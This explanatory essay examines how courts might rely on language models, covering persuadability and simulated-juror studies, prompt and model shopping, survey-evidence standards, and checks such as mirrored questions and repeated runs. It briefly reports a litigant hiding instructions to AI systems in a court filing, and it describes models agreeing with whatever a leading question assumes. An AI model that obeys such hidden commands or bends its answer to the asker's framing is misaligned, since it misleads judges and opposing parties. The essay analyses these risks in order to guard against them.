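Suttle and Lillis, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge who always agrees with the more skilful advocate and one who never changes their mind are both bad judges. They quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness".

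To measure where models fall between these extremes, they built 15 scenarios from appeals that had split the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Others acted as judges, reading the facts and some of the arguments before choosing a winner. Because the facts and law stayed the same while the advocates changed, the experiment could separate the effect of the case from the effect of the advocacy.

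The deposit dispute can illustrate a simplified version of the comparison, with invented numbers. A strong advocate argues for the tenant and a weak one for the landlord, and the tenant wins 70 of 100 trials. The advocates then switch sides, and the tenant wins 45. The facts and the law are the same, so the 25-point gap comes from the advocates. A gap of 100 points would mean the stronger advocate always won, whichever side they argued.

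The right size for the gap is harder to determine. If the strong advocate noticed that the landlord had never shown the age of the paint and the weak one missed it, a good judge should give that point weight. If both made the same points and one merely wrote better, the gap should be close to zero. Suttle and Lillis chose questions with no agreed answer, so the result alone can't show whether a model was too easily persuaded. A tester would also need to know whether the argument's legal content or its style persuaded the model.

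Suttle and Lillis also ran trials in which only one party argued, and how persuadable the models seemed depended on whether there was an opponent. Results from one-sided conversations therefore don't show how a model would treat two opposing parties. A model that weighs two briefs sensibly may also still give way to a litigant who argues alone.

A model that treats both sides fairly but responds to the quality of arguments will still give an advantage to a landlord with a better lawyer or drafting tool. The same is true of human judges, and a chatbot could narrow the gap by giving the tenant a competent brief. But a court that used one model for thousands of cases would repeat the same weakness in all of them, and lawyers could test arguments on the model in advance until they found one that worked.

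#### What a defendant's statement does to simulated jurors

A defendant who speaks in court wants an acquittal. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested whether such statements influence models that play jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, covering about 400 possible charges under US law, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two versions of the defendant with different backgrounds. Twelve simulated jurors judged each version with and without a statement of about 15 sentences that justified the defendant's conduct, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy.

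Wu ran the test on 20 models and reports 432,000 decisions, although 12 jurors, 4 versions and 500 cases for each model would give 480,000. A legal expert rated the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest charge). Wu compared each juror's verdict with and without the statement. The next table shows five models. A positive average means the statements made verdicts more lenient.

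| Model | Average reduction in severity | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Statements made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models. The average changes were small on a 15-point scale, and 68% to 86% of verdicts did not change. Wu concludes that emotional persuasion can backfire because jurors may take it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency, as studies of human jurors have also found.

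This is some evidence against the idea that models simply give in to whoever pleads with them. However, adding a statement changes the facts as well as the tone. In Wu's example, a woman accused of killing her partner tells the jury that he came at her with a bottle and that she reacted in fear. Her statement supports self-defence, but she also effectively admits that she struck the blow, which no witness had seen. A juror could reasonably reach a harsher verdict because of that admission, whether it sounded emotional or calm.

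Some changes may also be random variation. The number of decisions per case implies that each simulated juror judged each version only once, so the study has no control for this. GPT-5.5's changes split almost evenly between lenient and harsh, as chance alone would tend to produce. Gemini 3 Flash's changes were almost three times as likely to be lenient as harsh, and Claude Opus 4.6's were clearly more often harsh, so the statements probably had an effect on those two models.

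Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research in which about 66 to 75% of human jurors kept their first impression. The comparison is loose because those jurors formed a view and then heard more, while the models seem to have judged the two versions in separate prompts, with no first impression to keep. The human studies also can't confirm that a model's reasons resemble a juror's.

A defence lawyer could rehearse a statement with such a simulation, as some lawyers already do, but the results here depend too much on the model. The same statements tended to help defendants judged by Gemini 3 Flash and hurt those judged by Qwen3. A lawyer who tried only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about how a human jury would react.

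#### Instructions hidden in a filing

A litigant has also hidden instructions to AI systems in a court filing. Unlike leading questions, these are commands that the judge and the other party are not supposed to see. The other party can rebut a slanted argument but not text it doesn't know is there. Neutral wording in the judge's question wouldn't help either, because the commands are in the document.

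## What a court should check before relying on a model's answer

Judge Newsom anticipated prompt shopping in his *Snell* opinion, which Losey reprints. He wrote that lawyers and judges might try to "reverse-engineer a preferred answer" by going from model to model or adjusting their questions. But he noted that people already hunt through dictionaries for helpful definitions, and nobody thinks courts should give up dictionaries because of it. He suspected that models were harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least when users fully disclose their research, as he had tried to do.

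Newsom's comparison is uneven because it sets a fully disclosed use of a model against the ordinary use of dictionaries, and he admits that judges rarely explain why they chose one definition over another. If judges disclosed both equally, dictionaries would be easier to check, because there are only so many of them and their text stays the same. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down a mask requirement on public transport, partly because she read the word "sanitation" narrowly. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accuse her of cherry-picking definitions and report that two later scholarly analyses of the same text reached the opposite conclusion. Those analyses came too late to change the ruling, but the scholars could look up everything she had left out. Pruss and Allen expect "LLM shopping" to become the new dictionary shopping, and it would be harder to check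 because nobody can look up every question a lawyer might have typed.

Newsom also considered whether a litigant could plant text online for models to learn from. He thought this impractical because models train on text up to a cutoff date, and one older model had trained on more than 400 billion words. His reasoning is weaker for chatbots that search the web, because they can find a page that a party published last week. For a similar reason, Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o, which could browse and might have found information about the test cases.

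### How much the other side can find out

An opponent's chances of showing that a model's answer was picked from several depend on where the answer appears. The chances are best with an expert report, because US federal procedure requires it to include the facts or data the expert considered, and the other side can ask the expert under oath which other prompts they tried. A brief has no witness to question, and the lawyer may claim that the discarded chats are confidential work product. When a judge consults a model while drafting an opinion, the parties never see the draft, and they learn of the chat only after the ruling, if the judge discloses it at all.

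The opponent can always put the quoted question to the same model again. Whether that helps depends on how the lawyer got the answer.

Suppose the insurer's lawyer in *Snell* wants ChatGPT to answer that installing a trampoline is not landscaping. It gave that answer in 18 of Lee and Egbert's 100 runs. If each run independently has an 18% chance of giving it, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.82ⁿ.

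| Tries | Chance of at least one "no" |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 98% |

A lawyer who wants a "no" can keep asking the same question until the model gives one, which on average takes five or six tries and a few minutes. The lawyer can then attach that chat to the brief, with the exact question and the full reply. Nothing in the exhibit is false, and the lawyer never had to reword the question to lean toward "no".

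Rerunning the question works well here, because an opponent who asks it 20 times should get only three or four noes. A court could also make this kind of selection harder by requiring ten runs instead of one. At least six of the ten would come out "no" in only about one batch in 270, so the lawyer would need about 2,700 queries on average to get a favourable batch. That would be tedious by hand but easy with a short program.

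Rerunning a lawyer's question doesn't reveal whether the lawyer searched for a favourable wording, because the opponent will probably get the same answer from the same wording. Scher took eight disputes about the meaning of legal texts from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For each dispute, GPT-4 Turbo answered 100 paraphrases of one question on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Scher calculated each score from the model's probabilities, so chance explains little of the variation between paraphrases.

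One dispute was over whether Amazon warehouse workers were in "authorized attendance" under Oregon law, and so entitled to pay, while they waited in security lines. The model's scores for different wordings of the question clustered around 0, 50 and 100. Amazon's lawyer could quote a wording that scored near 0, and the workers' lawyer one that scored near 100. Each could repeat that wording ten times and truthfully report that the model was consistent.

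The choice of model can have the same effect. Nielsen and colleagues put Newsom's trampoline question to two models ten times each in March 2025. GPT-4 answered "yes" eight times and leaned toward it twice, while Gemini 1.5 leaned toward "no" all ten times. According to Scher, Choi's study found almost no agreement among eight models on questions of ordinary meaning. The models' agreement score was 0.051, compared with 0.285 for 1,007 people who answered the same questions.

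Shopping for a favourable wording only works on questions where the answers vary. When Scher asked whether a man had "abducted" a woman by dragging her 35 to 40 feet into a cornfield, the lowest of the 100 scores was 77.61. A defence lawyer could have tried all 100 wordings without finding a "no". But lawyers have more reason to consult a model about disputes like the Amazon case, where a definition might decide the outcome.

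### What courts expect of surveys

Courts already deal with a similar problem in trademark disputes, where a company may hire an expert to ask shoppers whether two products come from the same maker. If the question is suggestive, it can cause the confusion that the survey is meant to measure.

The main US reference on the subject is *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the research arm of the federal courts and the National Academies publish for judges. The law firm Dechert dates the current edition to 31 December 2025 and expects courts to consult it when they rule on expert evidence. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman write that whoever offers a survey should describe its design, execution and analysis in detail, including possible sources of bias, so that the court and the other side can examine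 every question for objectivity and clarity. The guide has separate sections on biased wording, the lawyers' role in designing the survey, and what respondents knew about who was paying for it.

Diamond (2011), in the previous edition of the *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, also tells judges to ask about probes, the follow-up questions interviewers use when an answer is unclear. The survey's designers should have made sure that the probes were not leading and that interviewers used them consistently. The nearest equivalent in a chat is the user's second message, and "Are you sure?" would be a poor probe if the user sent it only after unwelcome answers. The National Law Review, a trade publication, also advises lawyers to avoid leading questions in surveys.

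*Universal City Studios v. Nintendo* (1984) shows how strict courts can be about leading survey questions. Universal claimed that the video game Donkey Kong traded on its rights in King Kong, and its survey asked whether the makers of the King Kong films had approved or authorised the game. The federal appeals court in New York called this an obvious leading question because it suggested its own answer, and Universal lost despite the survey. Although people could easily have answered "no", the question supplied a connection they might never have made themselves. By that standard, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" is open to objection too, even though a trial lawyer could ask a witness that question without leading.

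Survey experts also use control groups. For example, 30% of shoppers who see the defendant's label might say that the plaintiff made the product, while 12% say so after seeing a similar label without the disputed feature. The expert would attribute only the difference, 18 percentage points, to that feature. The other 12 points reflect guessing and any effect of the question itself. A lawyer can borrow this method by asking the model whether something that plainly isn't landscaping, such as replacing a kitchen tap, is "landscaping". If the model often says yes to such questions, its yes about the trampoline is weak evidence.

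Diamond and colleagues contrast surveys with witnesses whom a party picks. The party doesn't have to say how it chose them, is unlikely to choose anyone who disagrees with it, and has discussed the case with them beforehand. A chat that a lawyer picked from several is closer to such a witness than to a survey. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare a model's answer to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They note that the federal rule on expert testimony, Rule 702, requires reliable methods, and argue that a method is unreliable if small changes to the prompt reverse the result.

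#### Where the comparison fails

A prompt can meet every standard for neutral wording and still measure the wrong thing. In a trademark case, the court needs to know what shoppers believe, but a model's conclusion about a tenant's deposit is not a fact in the dispute. Even when the question is how the public uses a word, the model only predicts what people would say. Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of surveying people who buy breakfast cereal to find out the temperature of the sun, where no improvement in the questions would make the answers useful.

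A survey can cost thousands of dollars, which limits how many a party can run and discard. A chat costs almost nothing, so a court has more reason to ask about discarded chats than about discarded surveys.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to test than shoppers are. An opponent can change one word of the question and put it to the same model in a new chat, whereas shoppers who have already answered will remember the first question. This works only while the vendor still offers that model.

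Diamond and colleagues describe *Wilhoite v. Olin*, a case with some 10,000 plaintiffs in which the two sides drafted a survey together and neutral third parties carried it out in place of the usual written questions and depositions. Parties who want to consult a model could likewise avoid selection altogether by agreeing on the wording, the model and the number of runs before anyone sees an answer. If they can't agree, the judge could run one wording from each side and report both results.

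### The checks

These checks matter when someone relies on the fact that a model gave a certain answer. If a brief only borrows an argument from a model, the judge can weigh the argument and look up its sources, no matter how many attempts it took to get the argument.

| What to ask for | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Every prompt tried, including discarded ones | The quoted answer was the exception, or the lawyer kept rewording the question until it came out right |
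| The full conversation, from the first message | The user had already stated a side or an opinion, or had objected to an earlier answer |
| The settings, including any standing instructions, memory of past chats and web search | The model had information about the asker or the case that the quoted question doesn't show |
| The model's exact version and the date | Whether anyone can still repeat the test |
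| A neutral control | How much of the answer came from the wording |
| Mirrored questions | The model agrees with whichever answer the question suggests |
| Repeated runs of each wording, in new chats | The quoted answer is rare |
| The same question about a clear example and a clear non-example | The model has a habit of saying yes or no |
| The same questions put to another model | The result depends on the lawyer's choice of model |

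A court can easily overlook a model's memory of past chats. Nielsen and colleagues note that ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, and that OpenAI later added temporary chats that don't. Suppose a lawyer who has worked on the landlord's case for months opens a new chat in the same account and asks, "May the landlord keep all, part or none of the deposit?" The printed exhibit will look like a neutral control, but the model may have access to earlier chats that show whom the lawyer represents. The tenant's lawyer can test for this by repeating the question in a temporary chat.

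Scher, following Choi, points out that the temperature setting can make a model look more or less certain than it is. If an answer depends on a single word and the model answers "no" 18% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "no" about 5% of the time at 0.5 and almost never near zero. A result of "yes" in 50 of 50 runs may therefore reflect the temperature more than how strongly the model favors "yes". To address this, Nielsen and colleagues tested two temperature settings and got the same trampoline result with both.

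Newsom's disclosure shows why dates matter. His appendix doesn't say when he asked his questions, and Google had replaced Bard with Gemini about three months before the court issued the opinion, so readers could no longer check the Bard answers by the time it came out.

In an invented example, a landlord's brief reports that a model's answer allowed him to keep the whole deposit in 19 of 20 runs. The tenant's lawyer obtains the prompt and runs two other prompts on the same model.

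| Question | Runs in which the landlord may keep it all |
| --- | --- |
| Landlord's: "Given that scuffed walls are damage, can the landlord keep the deposit?" | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral: "May the landlord keep all, part or none of the deposit?" | 8 of 20 |
| Mirrored: "Given that scuffs are ordinary wear, must the landlord return the deposit?" | 2 of 20 |

The model's answer depends on what the question assumes about the scuffs, and that is the point the court has to decide. The brief's count of 19 out of 20 therefore deserves no weight. If the counts had been 19, 18 and 17, the wording would have made little difference, and the judge could go on to consider whether the answer is right.

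A court needs to check more than whether a model answers consistently across paraphrases. In five of Scher's eight disputes, GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly the same answer to every paraphrase. One of these disputes, over whether a Secretary of Homeland Security could retroactively approve a rule, had divided the judges, yet no paraphrase scored below 99.79, so the answers gave no sign of another reading. In another, about unpaid estate tax, the model overwhelmingly preferred the reading that the court's majority rejected. The answer was "yes" in all five disputes, and none of the prompts Scher quotes asks its question the other way round, so a habit of agreeing could account for some of the apparent certainty.

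A court can't easily verify that a lawyer's log of exchanges with a model is complete, since the lawyer can use a second account. It can ask the lawyer to certify in writing that the log is complete, which at least exposes the lawyer to sanctions for lying. If the lawyer has kept no record, the judge can ignore the model's verdict and read the rest of the brief as usual.

### When the judge asks the question

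Scher argues that a judge who consults a chatbot about a pending case may be breaking the rules on *ex parte* communications, which are contacts about a case without the parties. The code of conduct for US federal judges forbids judges to start or consider *ex parte* communications but doesn't define the term. The ban can be read narrowly, to cover only contacts with one side, such as a call to the prosecutor, or broadly, to cover contacts with any outsider. The commentary to the American Bar Association's model code, from which the federal code derives, covers contacts with law professors.

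A chatbot isn't a party, so Scher's argument depends on the broad reading. He considers a chat a contact rather than research because a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, whereas a web page shows everyone the same text, and because using a chatbot resembles a conversation. He also argues that the exceptions don't apply. Judges may consult their own staff, and they may get written advice from a disinterested "expert on the law" if the parties have a chance to object and respond. Courts have refused to treat computer consultants and a university department director as legal experts. Scher thinks general chatbots don't qualify either, because their training includes too little case law and they may misstate local rules.

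Scher argues that good intentions are no defence, even if a judge like Newsom wasn't trying to help either side. What counts is whether a judge's outside contact makes the process look unfair. In *In re Kaufman*, a West Virginia judge had phoned a medical centre to speed up a payment to an injured infant, and the state's highest court still found the call improper.

Scher's argument is weakest where it extends the rule from people to programs. All the outsiders in Scher's examples were people, who could have interests in a case and could pass on private information about it. Judges also use search engines, which give different users different results, and nobody calls those searches conversations. No court decision that Scher cites applies the rule to a chatbot.

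Even if the rule doesn't apply, following the procedure for consulting a legal expert would solve much of the problem with leading questions. The judge would send the parties the proposed prompt and later the replies, and give them time to respond. In *Snell*, the lawyers first saw the trampoline question in Newsom's appendix, once the case was over. Under this procedure, they could have objected to its wording before he asked it. Scher warns that a judge will accept a reply that fits their view and disregard one that doesn't. The procedure would also limit that danger, because the parties would see both replies.

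### What current rules require

Nielsen and colleagues report that several US judges require human review of any text a language model generates for a filing. Such review can catch an invented case, but it doesn't stop a lawyer from getting six answers and submitting only the favourable one. Compliance is also hard to judge. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges with such requirements and found none that disclosed the use of a model. Scher cites a 2024 industry report in which 79% of lawyers used AI in their daily practice. The filings may have complied, since lawyers can use AI for other work, but the contrast suggests that disclosure rules miss a lot of AI use.

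Guidance on AI for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, warns that the quality of an answer depends on how the judge uses the tool, including the prompts. It doesn't tell judges to also ask the opposite question or to record what they asked.

The US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. A party offering a chat as evidence of what "landscaping" means would have to show that the method was reliable, and the judge could ask for the log, the control and the repeated runs. The draft covers evidence that parties offer, so it would not apply to a judge's own chats.
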